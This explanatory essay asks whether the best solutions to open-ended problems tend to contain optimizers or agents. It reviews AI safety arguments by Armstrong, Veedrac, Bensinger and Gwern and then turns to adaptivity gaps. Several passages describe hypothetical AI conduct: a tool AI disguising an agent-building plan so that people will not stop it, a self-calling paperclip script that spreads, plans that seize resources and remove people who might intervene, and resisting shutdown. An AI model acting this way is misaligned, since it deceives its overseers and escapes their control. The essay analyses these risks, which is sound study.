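# Why the best solutions to open-ended problems tend to contain optimizers

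## What it means for a solution to contain an optimizer

An optimizer is a process that compares possibilities by some objective and picks those that score well, or moves towards them. Engineers mostly use optimizers to find solutions. For example, a program might try thousands of wing shapes and return the one with the least drag. The wing itself doesn't compare anything. But a solution can also be an optimizer. A search for the strongest possible chess player produces a program that searches through moves while it plays. Several writers on AI safety think hard, open-ended problems usually lead to solutions of this second kind. If they are right, an AI system that has no goals and only answers questions could still produce an answer with a goal built into it.

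A problem is open-ended if it specifies a result to reach or a quantity to increase but leaves the means open, as "cure this disease" does, unlike "multiply these two numbers". A solution is whatever is delivered in response, such as a fact, design, plan, or program. A contained optimizer is part of the delivered solution and runs when someone uses it. A static solution, such as a molecule or a proof, does no optimizing after delivery. An agent is an optimizer that chooses actions in the world to bring about outcomes, using a model of what those actions would do. Many optimizers are not agents.

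### The claim in two strengths

The strong form of the claim is that the best solution to any hard open-ended problem contains an agent. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong comes close to this in *Tools want to become agents*. He imagines a "tool AI", a system that only works out plans and reports them, and argues that, whatever the goal, its best plan will nearly always be for people to turn the tool itself into an agent that pursues that goal. The plan might do this less openly, by copying the tool's software into an agent or by arranging for people to keep consulting the tool and following its advice.

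The weak form of the claim is that good solutions to open-ended problems often contain some optimizing process, which may be as modest as a scheduling routine that reruns every morning. Nobody disputes that this happens, but it is still an open question how often, for which problems, and how much the contained optimizer can do.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, holds a position somewhere in between, which the blogger Raemon paraphrased as a dialogue in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* Suppose someone listed every possible plan for curing cancer and ranked the plans by how likely they were to work. On this view, most of the promising plans would involve something that picks its steps by their consequences and gathers resources along the way. Because this claim is about most plans, a few exceptions wouldn't refute it, whereas a single hard open-ended problem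 whose best solution is a molecule would refute the strong form. Evidence for the weak form doesn't carry over to the strong form. A chess engine is a good example of a contained optimizer, but it is almost no evidence that the best solution to any problem is an agent, because its model covers only chess.

Defenders of some version of the claim include Armstrong and Wentworth, Machine Intelligence Research Institute co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A later essay, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, defends a version for AI that can do hard, novel science. Critics include Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the engineer Eric Drexler, whose *Reframing Superintelligence* was reviewed on Slate Star Codex. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts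 that the claim holds for many tasks below the very hardest, and he and Yudkowsky began a long written debate about it in September 2021.

### Where the optimizer sits

A vaccine can be found by an optimizer and rely on another to work without containing one. Researchers find it by making candidates, testing them, and keeping the ones that protect. The vaccine itself does no searching. It relies on an optimizer that already exists, the patient's immune system, which multiplies the cells whose antibodies bind the vaccine's target well.

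People often confuse containing an optimizer with having been found by one or relying on one. The fact that a cure took an enormous search to find is no evidence that the cure itself searches. The plan "hire a good lawyer" works only because some lawyer will weigh options on the client's behalf, but the plan itself is four words and contains no optimizer. If the client had asked for a legal department, the solution would be the people in it, who are optimizers. Whether a solution contains an optimizer therefore depends on what the asker receives.

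It is sometimes unclear whether a plan contains an optimizer. A commenter under Raemon's dialogue pointed out that a complete plan for winning a chess game is too large to write down, so an AI system asked for one might suggest an opening move and tell the user to look at the board and ask again. The plan then relies at every turn on the program that produced it. Armstrong counts arrangements like this as an indirect way of turning a tool into an agent. That seems fair as a description of the program together with an obedient user, though the instructions themselves contain no optimizer.

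### From bottle caps to companies

| Case | What it compares | By what objective | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Nothing | None (its designer had one) | The water in one bottle |
| Thermostat | The measured temperature with the set one | A small difference | The heating in one building |
| Binary search | The entry it is looking for with the middle entry of a sorted list, halving the list each time | A match | The answer it returns |
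| Route planner | Routes across a stored map | Short travel time | A line on a screen, and through it the driver |
| Chess engine | Moves, and the replies to them, many turns deep | A winning position | The pieces on one board |
| Company | Products, suppliers, staff, investments, anything its managers think of | Profit, roughly, mixed with the managers' own aims | Markets, workers, laws, and any new optimizers it sets up |

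How much a system compares is separate from how far its effects reach. Binary search can search a trillion entries and affect only its own output, while a thermostat handles a single number and turns on a boiler. Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents, which *Tools versus agents* quotes, depends only on reach. His tool calculates which action would maximize some parameter and reports it, while his agent does the same calculation and carries the action out. By that standard, connecting a route planner to a steering wheel turns it from a tool into an agent without changing its search.

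A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, so anyone who defines optimizers by their results has to explain why a cap is not one. The example comes from Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, and Filan gives Abram Demski at least half the credit for it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that searches through options for ones that score high on an objective the system itself represents. A bottle cap does no such search, though the person who designed it did. Hubinger and colleagues needed a strict definition because they were studying what they named mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves run an optimization process.

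Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an "optimizing system" by its behaviour, as one that moves towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points and keeps doing so after a disturbance. A bottle cap does not qualify, because a water molecule that escapes the bottle does not return. A team of builders does, because if someone removes a wall at night, they put it up again the next day. A tree also qualifies, since it can grow a new trunk after someone cuts it at the base, although it has no separate part that optimizes the rest. The definition covers more than agents but excludes some AI systems, such as a network that identifies faces in photographs.

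Researchers at Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents, acknowledge that the terminology is not settled. Under Flint's definition, almost any device with feedback counts as an optimizer, which makes the weak form of the claim almost trivially true. Under the stricter definition of Hubinger and colleagues, even a very capable steering system does not count if it works by formula. It seems best to count the thermostat as an optimizer, since it compares a reading with a target and moves the temperature towards that target, and then to ask how much each contained optimizer compares and how far its effects reach.

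### Selection and control

Demski draws a finer distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019), arguing that the word "optimizer" covers two clusters of things, selection and control. His model of selection is simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm that builds a candidate, gets a score for it, alters it and tries again, perhaps millions of times. Every candidate stays available, a bad try wastes only computing time, and only the final output matters. His model of control is a heat-seeking missile. The missile flies one path, each turn changes which turns remain possible, and the full result is known only when it is too late to change course. A later essay, *Control vs Selection*, describes a selection counterpart to the missile, a device that could teleport its user to any point in space and back, so that the user could find the target by trying places.

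Optimization has to be measured differently in a search and in a guided missile. A search that picks the best of a million candidates has narrowed the field by a factor of a million, or about twenty halvings. The missile has no list of candidates, so someone has to imagine the paths it might have flown and decide what an unguided missile would have done. They may also have to guess the objective.

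Demski does not claim a sharp boundary between selection and control. His hardest case is the multi-armed bandit, the problem of playing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. He classes it as control because every pull wins or loses real money, though it resembles selection in that the machines never change. Similarly, if trials of a solution to an open-ended problem have no consequences, someone can do all the optimizing before delivery, but if every trial counts and the facts come in slowly, part of the optimizing has to happen during use.

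Selection and control can also contain each other. A chess program faces a control problem, because it plays each game once, and it solves that problem by selection, trying out moves in its model of the board before making one. Demski thinks the best known way to build very powerful controllers is to put search inside them, which is a more technical version of the weak form of the claim. Such a search can pick the best option in its model and still fail in the world if the model is wrong. A selection process can also produce controllers that don't seem to search. Evolution, for example, has produced plants, which cope with complicated surroundings without any apparent search.

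Joar Skalse, one of Hubinger's co-authors, draws a closely related line in *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019). In the first sense an optimizer solves a formal optimization problem. In the second it pushes its environment in a particular direction, as people do. A linear-program solver, which finds the quantities that maximize a total under a set of constraints, is an optimizer in the first sense only. Its objective ranks lists of numbers. No list scores higher because the operator left the room or because somebody bought more servers, so the search has no tendency to favour such events, however fast the hardware. Skalse contrasts it with a machine that solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from switching it off. These are different machines, and the first may well be the better solver. He also gives a case of the reverse: a simple learning system that keeps a table of how well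 each action has paid and comes to steer its surroundings without running any optimization algorithm. (Picking the highest entry in a table is arguably a very small one.)

Skalse objects that some well-known arguments jump from the first sense to the second. He cites a passage in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where software that plans its own search finds a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and removing people who might interrupt. In the comments, one reader replied that every computation is a physical event, so every solver acts on its environment. This reply is too weak, because a solver can affect its environment, for example by warming a room, without steering it. A better objection is that a solver might search for the program that delivers the answer soonest in real time, and a program that acquires extra hardware would then score well. The same commenter noted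 that estimating speed by a fixed formula would fix this.

Whether a solver is an optimizer in the second sense depends mainly on what its candidates are and where their scores come from, rather than on its raw strength. As another commenter observed, a plain solver would look like one if someone encoded the workings of the world as a formula and asked it for actions that reach a goal. Open-ended requests push in that direction, because answers to a request like "cure this disease" are ranked by what happens outside the computer.

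### What "best" depends on

In a reply to Raemon's dialogue, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy, and asked why the claim holds for some and not others. Even the chess task has no best solution until someone specifies the terms.

One of those terms is the scoring rule. If the score is the result of play under the rules of chess, a strong engine scores best. If the score is the probability that the asker beats this grandmaster on the day, other kinds of plan could also score well. A commenter suggested asking the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, as a hint that the asker knows about an affair. Armstrong means by the best plan the one that uses the asker's resources most effectively and economically, while Wentworth's imaginary list ranks plans by their chance of working. A plan that uses many resources on three backups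 could top Wentworth's list and do badly by Armstrong's standard. It also matters whether only the top answer counts. Ngo grants that highly agentic systems would do these tasks better, but denies that a system has to be highly agentic to do them very well.

Limits on length and running time matter as much. Suppose the opponent has thirty legal replies at each turn and the game lasts forty moves. A written plan that covers every line of play would need about 30<sup>40</sup>, or 10<sup>59</sup>, branches, so any plan of reasonable length must contain a rule for finding moves, or a pointer to something that finds them. A tight limit on thinking time instead favours precomputation, in which the designer optimizes beforehand and stores the results as rules, tables or network weights. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same pattern in trained models, with penalties on description length (the number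 of bits needed to write a solution down) favouring contained optimizers and penalties on running time disfavouring them. Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* calls the two ends of this scale direct and amortised optimization. A direct optimizer searches for the best response at run time, and an amortised one evaluates a function it learned earlier. Most capable real systems, including people, seem to mix the two.

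The last term is how much the author of the solution knows when writing it. If the author knew every move the grandmaster would make, forty moves on an index card would win the game. That card is a fixed plan, a list of steps that does not depend on what happens along the way. Without that knowledge, the asker needs an adaptive policy, a rule that chooses each step based on what has happened so far. An adaptive policy need not search. It can be a short table of if-then rules, which is enough for perfect play in a game as small as tic-tac-toe.

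## The case that the best plan builds an agent

When events are too hard to predict for a plan to list a response to each one, the plan can include something that will work out the responses later. Armstrong, the blogger Veedrac and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have each argued that strong plans for ambitious goals tend to do this, or something just as dangerous, even when whatever produced the plan had no goal.

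### Armstrong's tool

In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong concludes that a tool AI's best plan is nearly always to turn the tool into an agent. The plan has to make good use of the asker's resources, such as energy, money and social power, and the AI is one of those resources. It is smart, might be able to improve itself, and does its kind of work better than anything else available, so the best plan puts it to work on the goal. Armstrong adds that the smarter the AI is, the better this plan becomes. The "want" in his title is figurative, since the program only ranks plans.

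This argument only works if the program can plan with the AI as a resource. One reader suggested that tools start to become agents when they can model their own workings and how those might change. A route planner's map contains roads but not the planner itself, so it will never recommend running itself as an agent, however well it ranks routes. A planner whose description of the world is broad enough to cure diseases would probably include AI systems in it, including itself.

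The asker has already used the AI's intelligence to get the plan, so turning the AI into an agent adds something only if more intelligence would help while the plan is carried out. If the goal is to prove a theorem, the AI can put the proof in its answer, and there is nothing left for an agent to do. If the goal is to run a profitable airline, a great deal of thinking remains after the plan is written. Armstrong's "almost any goal" does not account for this difference.

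A defender of the argument in the discussion went further and described how the tool could deceive people without intending to. Suppose it ranks plans by their chance of success, and two plans are at the top. Plan A is to make the AI an agent and give it resources, and it is described that way. Plan B has the same content but is described as giving everyone a hug and a pony. People would recognize plan A and stop it, but they wouldn't object to plan B until it was too late, so the tool ranks plan B higher and proposes it. Another reader doubted this and expected a single-minded system to answer bluntly ("remove my restrictions and tell me to cure cancer"), because an elaborate disguise would be a less efficient way to reach the goal.

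Which of them is right depends on how the program scores its plans. If the score measures how well a plan would work if people carried it out in full, disguising the plan doesn't raise its score. If the score predicts what will happen once people have read the plan, a misleading description can raise it. Armstrong's basic argument requires only the first kind of score, while the story about the pony requires the second.

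### Tasks with an end

The main objection in the discussion was that a tool given a finite task would not create agents. By default, the objector wrote, a tool does nothing, and if someone tells it to "do X and stop", creating agents with the goal X would disobey the instruction to stop. Asked for a million paperclips, it would not become an agent with a lasting goal of making paperclips. The reply was that "stop" applies to the tool's own computation, not to the plan. A tool can suggest a plan that begins with switching on an agent, then stop as instructed.

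The reply seems correct, but it answers only part of the objection. An agent that makes a million paperclips and shuts itself down is still an agent, so a finite goal does not rule out agents, though it does make a lasting agent with unlimited aims less likely to be the best answer.

The objector then proposed giving tools only closed goals rather than open-ended ones, and claimed to do this with every use of Google Maps, which sends people where they ask to go. Another commenter answered that "get from A to B" is open-ended until someone adds that the traveller has an ordinary car, must obey traffic laws and can't jump over a traffic jam, all of which Google's engineers had added in advance. The objector finally argued that a system with a human grasp of language would infer such limits from context, as a person does. The reply was that the objector had stopped claiming that the problem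 was closed and was now claiming that the designers had built a system that treats it as closed, when building such a system was the original difficulty.

On the narrower question of what good solutions contain, the Google Maps example supports the objector. Once the limits are in place, the best answer is a list of turns, which contains no optimizer. But a task with a finite goal is still open-ended if the ranking of solutions rewards something without a limit. One commenter imagined a machine with two modules, each useful for a different type of problem. When its owner asks it to solve a problem of the first type as cheaply as possible, it sells the second module on eBay and puts the money towards the cost. The task was small and had a clear end, but "as cheaply as possible" had no limit. The same is true of "as surely as possible", because a plan to make a million paperclips can always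 become slightly more certain to succeed by adding a spare factory, or something to watch over the first one.

Armstrong describes the tool argument as "somewhat weaker" than the argument with the slogan "satisficers want to become maximisers". A satisficer is an agent that accepts any result above a set threshold, while a maximizer tries to get as much as it can. A satisficer may not stay as modest as its designers hope. A competent maximizer of the same quantity will clear the threshold if anything can, so the satisficer can accept building or becoming one whenever that is possible.

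Suppose a satisficer needs a 90 per cent chance of having a hundred paperclips by Friday. Ordering them from a shop gives 97 per cent, and building a maximizer gives 99.9. Both meet the threshold, and nothing in the satisficer's goal favours the shop. If the shops are shut and every ordinary method gives 60 per cent, building a maximizer may be the only acceptable option. So aiming for "good enough" does not rule out building a maximizer, and harder tasks leave fewer alternatives. If the shops are open, though, a satisficer that takes the first acceptable option it finds would probably order from one.

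### The paperclip script

Veedrac's 2022 essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story about a language model, a program that learned to predict text. The model is much less like a planner than Armstrong's tool, and Veedrac goes to some length to make it seem harmless. It has no wants or memory, and each use of it amounts to about ten seconds of human thought. It doesn't know what day it is or whom it works for, and it has no reason to care whether a question is about the real world or a fictional one.

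A user asks a model for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model returns a shell script, a short list of commands for a computer to run. The script prompts the model for a list of ideas, with a note that the request is part of a script to get the most paperclips by tomorrow and that the model can be queried again. It then prompts the model for code to carry out each idea, and runs that code. The script is under ten lines long. Its command for calling the model is a guess, because the model has no information about how its owner runs it.

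Veedrac argues that the model can propose building an agent without wanting to become one or planning beyond the end of its answer. Its training made it good at giving answers that work. A program that calls a language model is plausibly available, and a helpful expert asked for a better way might well suggest one. The model only has to recognize that such a program could be an answer that works.

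In the story the user reads the script, decides not to run it and buys the paperclips. Had the user run it, Veedrac writes, it might have crashed, sent thousands of emails or placed a dozen orders. In the worst case, one of the model's answers would be to improve the script by tracking the time left or recording results in a database. The improved versions would call the model more often and use it to find further improvements, until the best-organized branch shut down the others. A large and capable optimizer would then be running, although each call to the model would be no smarter than before.

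According to Veedrac, even the original script was an agent, because it had a stated goal and a small routine for pursuing it. That overstates what the script does, since it runs every suggestion and never checks which ones produced paperclips. Any choosing happens inside the model, when it selects which ideas to list. The script and the model together choose actions using some knowledge of their effects, so together they qualify as a simple agent. But they would score very low on Nate Soares's test for wanting, which is whether a system keeps steering around obstacles towards the same result. Real selection begins only in the worst case, when one branch compares itself with the others and closes them.

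If the user forbids the model to call itself, Veedrac's model suggests asking another model to write the script. If the user rules out agents and asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the advice leads to self-replicating nanotechnology, which would work very well as a factory but could kill everyone if somebody sent it the wrong instructions. If the user asks only for improvements to ordinary technology, the model helps to make much better computers, and someone else uses them to build a dangerous AI.

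By this stage the claim is no longer about agents, since neither a nanotechnology factory nor a faster chip needs to contain an optimizer. Veedrac accepts this. The tiger in the title is the danger that comes from very good answers to broad requests, and agents are the usual means by which it does harm. Replying to a reader's summary, Veedrac called agency a way to use power rather than a source of it; a dog, for example, is an agent but isn't very dangerous.

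Another reader pointed out in the discussion of the essay that most highly optimized results are harmless. For example, an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood is a number on paper, however remarkable the equipment that produced it. Veedrac answered that the number is safe because the set of possible answers is so narrow, and that the shortest program that would get the measurement made might not be safe. Veedrac also gave the line of best fit on a chart as an example of something optimal that does no optimizing. Veedrac thus concedes that highly optimized solutions can be static, at least when the request is narrow.

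The sharpest criticism came from a commenter who thought the essay presented an intuition as if it were an argument. This critic objected to a "high-level intuitive metaphorical view of consequentialism", meaning one that treats goal-directed behaviour as a single force that turns up everywhere. The critic also called the claim that agency is independent of optimization power clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two. (The wording about independence came from another reader's summary, which Veedrac had accepted as a reasonable takeaway.) Veedrac replied that working out the steps of a plan is a different skill from carrying the plan out or wanting someone to. The critic answered that people also have to think while they carry out plans, so it is misleading to suggest that all the thinking comes first and agency only carries out the result. Veedrac protested that the story's system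 does think step by step, generating each action when it is needed. The critic then admitted to not having read the essay closely, but kept the objection to the general position.

The critic's argument about independence is stronger than Veedrac's. A system that can look at results and think again will usually achieve more than an equally clever one that can't, so agency does add optimization power. This weakens Veedrac's general view but supports the claim that good plans contain optimizers, because it gives a reason to put some of the thinking inside the plan. The charge that the essay is a story is fair as a point about evidence. Veedrac shows how a model with no goals could hand its user an agent, but nothing in the story shows that the script would get more paperclips than the online order, which seems to have satisfied the user who placed it.

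### A plan drawn at random

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger imagines a plan with no author, drawn at random from every plan that could be written in an existing formal language, with the draw weighted by length. All anyone knows about the plan is that carrying it out would achieve some technological feat beyond present human ability, such as fast whole-brain emulation, which means copying a brain into software and running the copy at high speed. Bensinger argues that executing the plan would very probably kill everyone. He allows that some successful plans would be harmless, but thinks the vast majority would not.

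One reason he gives is that a feat this hard usually requires a great deal of new knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things. Another is that a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps that gather resources and remove threats. Humans are both a resource and a threat, since their bodies, food and air are useful material and they might build a rival AI with a different plan.

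The second of these reasons is an application of instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, serve many different goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it in 2012. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates it with a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Even a machine that only has to fetch coffee has a reason to stay in working order. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, formalizes the thesis by defining power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. It proves that, in a wide class of environments, the best policy for a randomly chosen goal tends to move towards states with more power.

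The idea behind the proof can be illustrated by a fork in a road, where the left branch leads to one town and the right branch leads to three. If each town is assigned a value at random, a traveller heading for the most valuable one will turn right three times out of four. The right branch is useful only because it leaves more options open. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly compares the branches of a decision, using an imaginary agent with randomly generated preferences, and treats a branch as a convergent goal when such an agent is likely to choose it.

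Bensinger argues that instrumental convergence holds for plans themselves, whether or not an agent carries them out. But Turner's proof averages over goals, using the best policy for each, while Bensinger averages over plans for one fixed goal. In the road example, if the fixed goal is the town on the left, every successful plan turns left and the extra options on the right are useless. So the proof does not establish Bensinger's claim. He needs a separate premise that the feat is hard enough for extra resources to help, which is plausible for whole-brain emulation.

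Bensinger's conclusion also requires plans that take so much power that people can't survive. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the thesis alone gives no reason to expect this. It compares AI systems with people, most of whom pursue money, though few rob banks to get it and hardly any seek permanent control over humanity. Bensinger could answer that people stop early because they have human values and because robbing banks tends to go badly for them, and that a plan drawn at random has neither restraint. The conclusion would then depend on how much power a given feat requires and whether the plan keeps gathering resources after it has enough.

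Weighting plans by length can also work for or against plans that gather resources. The usual version halves a plan's chance of coming up for each extra bit. Suppose a plan has a 1 per cent chance of working, and adding a step that gathers resources raises this to 50 per cent. If the step takes five bits to write, the longer plan is 32 times less likely to come up but 50 times more likely to work, so it appears about 1.6 times as often as the shorter one among successful plans. If the step takes ten bits, which is little more than one character of ordinary text, the longer plan appears only about a twentieth as often. But plans with plenty of resources can absorb mistakes, so many slightly different versions of them would also succeed, which makes such plans more common among the successes. Bensinger doesn't do this calculation, and it is hard to see how anyone could do it for a real plan.

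Even if Bensinger is right about resources, his argument applies to contained optimizers only when one of the plan's steps builds one. A plan that buys up land and stockpiles metal gathers resources without containing anything that compares options. The weighting by length still gives some reason to expect optimizers. A full set of instructions for emulating a brain would be enormous, while an instruction to build a program that works out the method could be fairly short, so the short plans that succeed may well include a search. That inference goes beyond Bensinger's argument, which is about how dangerous the plans are. He thinks the focus on agents is a common misunderstanding, and that any sequence of actions strong enough to reach the goal is dangerous.

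One objection is that no real system draws plans at random. Almost every possible string of letters is gibberish, but almost no published book is, because people write books on purpose. Engineers likewise test and fix their programs, so we can learn little about the typical possible program from the programs in use. An AI system that learned from human writing might produce plans that resemble human ones, including in leaving out things that people would never consider doing.

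Bensinger anticipates part of this. He argues that present methods are on track to produce systems that are closer, in the ways that matter, to randomly drawn plans than to the plans of a civilization of human geniuses, though he concedes in a note that neither is a particularly good approximation of machine learning systems. He explains there that people's confidence in plans comes from experience with weak plans, or with plans that human brains produced, and that powerful AI systems would offer neither assurance. This claim is much more modest than the one about the random draw, and easier to accept. Knowing that a plan will succeed is not enough to know that it is safe. How often a real system's successful plans would be dangerous depends on how the system finds them, so it can't be inferred from the random draw.

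### What building an agent has to beat

These arguments show that a good plan contains an agent only if building one is possible, is permitted and takes less effort than the other ways of reaching the goal. Armstrong meets the first condition by supposing that the asker already has a very capable AI. Veedrac's model assumes there is a command for calling a language model, and Bensinger includes every plan that anyone could write. The first condition has become the easiest of the three to meet. Programs in which a language model writes commands, runs them and calls further copies of itself are now ordinary commercial products.

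The person asking for a plan can refuse to switch on an agent, as the user in Veedrac's story did. Veedrac would expect the next-best answers to be dangerous as well, but the essay's examples, a new kind of factory and better computers, are not optimizers. A rule against agents would therefore lower the score of the best remaining plan, but none of the three writers estimates by how much.

They also don't compare the resources an agent needs with what the alternatives need. Someone has to build the agent, supply it with computing power and correct its mistakes, which is more trouble than it is worth for an order of paperclips. Gwern argues that agents are worth the trouble on harder problems because they can act on what they learn along the way, while Drexler thinks people can get most of the same benefit from a collection of limited tools. An agent gains more by learning along the way when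 the planner could have known less at the start.

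## When acting on new information beats a fixed plan

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since revised) makes the most general case for acting on information as it arrives. It responds to the proposal to build only tool AIs. Gwern expects agents to outcompete tools because agents are worth more to their owners and because a system that can act also gets better at working things out.

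### Why Gwern expects agents to win

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one step of a process can save at most the time that step takes. Gwern applies the law to high-frequency trading. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time each decision takes, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. Suppose the supervisor and the program each take 50 milliseconds. Making the program ten times faster cuts the total from 100 milliseconds to 55, of which the supervisor takes 50.

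People also make mistakes. In advanced chess, where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. According to Gwern, from around 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human errors, some as trivial as a mouse slip. People's role has since shrunk mostly to preparing openings.

The disadvantage of keeping a human in the loop depends on how often the process needs a decision. A company that chooses a factory site once in ten years loses little by spending a month on review. Gwern's economic argument is therefore strong for fast, frequent decisions but weak for slow, rare ones.

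Gwern's other argument is that a system learns and reasons better when it can choose what to observe and what to compute. An image-recognition network can use most of its computation on the ambiguous part of a photograph. It can also choose when to stop computing, provided its designers penalize each extra step, because otherwise it would continue for as long as possible. During training, it can select the examples it would learn most from. If it has seen 99 dogs and one cat, it can request more cats, whereas a random sample from the same source would contain mostly dogs. A robot arm benefits even more, because random movements almost never produce a successful grip and a recording of them contains almost nothing to learn from. A robot that tries its best guess, observes the result and adjusts can work its way towards a successful grip.

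Many of these choices happen before delivery. Engineers can train a classifier on examples it selected, then freeze it and ship it as a static solution that an optimizer helped to find. Other choices happen at run time, such as how long to compute on a photograph, but they affect only the program's own output. So Gwern's second argument is good support for the claim that strong solutions often contain some optimizing, but much weaker support for the claim that they contain agents. Gwern also concedes that agents are harder to build, sometimes need more data and can take far more computing to train, but expects their advantage to grow as tasks become harder and more valuable.

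### Is an agent always at least as good?

Gwern also gives what the essay calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match or beat a tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it behaves exactly like a tool, and it can do better when acting helps.

This compares the best agent with the best tool. Similarly, the best novel of up to 500 pages is at least as good as the best novel of up to 300, because the longer limit also allows every shorter book. That doesn't show that a particular author should write longer novels. Engineers also end up with whichever agent or tool they can find with the time and data they have, and a larger set of designs contains more bad ones too.

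Gwern notes that the proof holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and enough time left to benefit from its experiments. Suppose a workshop's standard method earns £10 a day. One of twenty alternatives earns £11 and the rest earn nothing, but nobody knows which is the good one. An agent that tries them one a day will, on average, lose £95 over nine and a half days before it finds the good one, and then gain £1 a day. It should therefore experiment if it has a year left, but keep the standard method if it has only a month. An agent that knew these odds would choose correctly in both cases, but one that has to discover them will lose money before it knows whether the information is worth the loss. Over a short period, a tool that recommends the standard method will do better than that agent.

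The proof also leaves out the tool's user, who can act on new information even when the tool only gives advice. For example, a driver who meets a closed road can ask a route planner for new directions and follow them. Adapting helps only if someone, either the user or the program, looks at the results and chooses the next step in time. The proof also assumes that the agent wants what the asker wants. An agent will limit itself to giving advice only when its own objective favours that.

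### One fault in 1,024 versions

Even a planner who knows very little at the start may gain nothing by adapting. Suppose a programmer has 1,024 successive versions of a program, knows that the last one fails, and wants to find the version that introduced the fault. Testing version *k* shows whether the fault arrived at or before that version. A programmer who uses each result to choose the next test starts with version 512, then tests 256 or 768, and so on. Each test halves the range, so ten tests are enough.

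A programmer who has to choose every test in advance needs 1,023 of them, one for each version except the last. Without a test of version 300, for example, the results would be the same whether the fault arrived in version 300 or version 301.

Suppose one of 1,024 bottles of wine contains a poison, and a laboratory can detect the poison in a mixture. The owner numbers the bottles from 0 to 1,023 in binary, using ten digits for each. The first test uses a drop from every bottle whose first digit is 1, the second a drop from every bottle whose second digit is 1, and so on. Writing 1 for each test that finds poison and 0 for each that doesn't gives the number of the bad bottle. The laboratory can run all ten tests at once. Waiting for each result before preparing the next test wouldn't reduce the number of tests needed, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 cases.

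Adapting saves 1,013 tests in one search and none in the other, even though both begin with 1,024 possibilities, because the searcher can ask different questions in each. In the version search, only a test of version 300 can separate 300 from 301, and that test is worth running only if earlier answers have narrowed the range to nearby versions. Each wine test splits the remaining bottles in half whatever the other results turn out to be.

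Gwern cites a general form of the same saving. In a simple learning problem, the number of examples needed to reduce the error to ε grows in proportion to 1/ε if nobody chooses the examples, but only in proportion to log(1/ε) if the learner chooses them. When ε is 1/1,024, 1/ε is 1,024 and log₂(1/ε) is 10.

Most of the saving comes from the first chance to react to results. A programmer who can see them only once before choosing the final batch of tests can test 31 versions spaced 32 apart, then run 31 more tests inside the block that contains the fault. That takes 62 tests instead of 1,023.

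### Measuring the gain

Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, proposed a measure of how much adapting can gain. For any instance *I* of a problem, let ADAPT(*I*) be the highest expected value that any adaptive policy reaches, and FIXED(*I*) the highest that any fixed plan reaches. The adaptivity gap is the largest ratio over all instances:

gap = sup<sub>*I*</sub> ADAPT(*I*) / FIXED(*I*)

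A fixed plan is an adaptive policy that ignores what it observes, so the gap is never below 1. Gwern's proof uses the same reasoning, but the gap also measures how large the advantage of adapting can be.

In the stochastic knapsack problem, someone packs items of known value into a bag of limited capacity and learns each item's size only by packing it. Fitting jobs of uncertain length into a working day is a similar problem. Dean and colleagues give an example with a bag of capacity 1 and three items worth 1 each. The first item has size 0.2 or 0.6 with equal chances, the second always has size 0.8, and the third has size 0.4 or 0.9 with equal chances. The best fixed order is first, second, third, which packs an average value of 1.5. An adaptive packer also starts with the first item, but then adds the second if the first was small and the third if it was large. This packs an average value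 of 1.75, which is 7/6 of the value from the best fixed order.

Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, focus on a harsher version of the knapsack problem, in which overfilling the bag forfeits everything. For example, a drone collecting samples uses an unpredictable amount of battery on each one and loses them all if the battery runs out. They prove that checking the battery level once can raise the expected value by up to 69 per cent over the best fixed plan, but no more.

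In other problems the uncertainty is about which attempts will succeed. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (Asadpour and Nazerzadeh, 2009) has an example that amounts to this. A funder can pay for 10,000 attempts on 100 problems, and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of solving its problem. The best fixed plan is 100 attempts on each problem, which solves about 63 of them. A funder who pays for attempts on one problem until one succeeds, then moves on to the next, will get about 96 solved.

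In stochastic probing, a related family of problems, the planner can run a limited set of tests before choosing what to use. Gupta, Nagarajan and Singla (2016), in *Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing*, and Bradac, Singla and Zuzic (2019), in *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing*, proved bounds on how much adapting can help. These bounds hold under almost any limit on the tests, as long as the planner can stop early. One application is kidney exchange, where doctors have a budget for expensive compatibility tests and want to match as many pairs as possible.

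| Problem | Proved adaptivity gap | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, losing only the item that overflows | Between 1.37 and 4 | Barak and Talgam-Cohen (lower), Dean and colleagues (upper) |
| Knapsack, losing everything on overflow | Between 2 and 8.47 | Barak and Talgam-Cohen |
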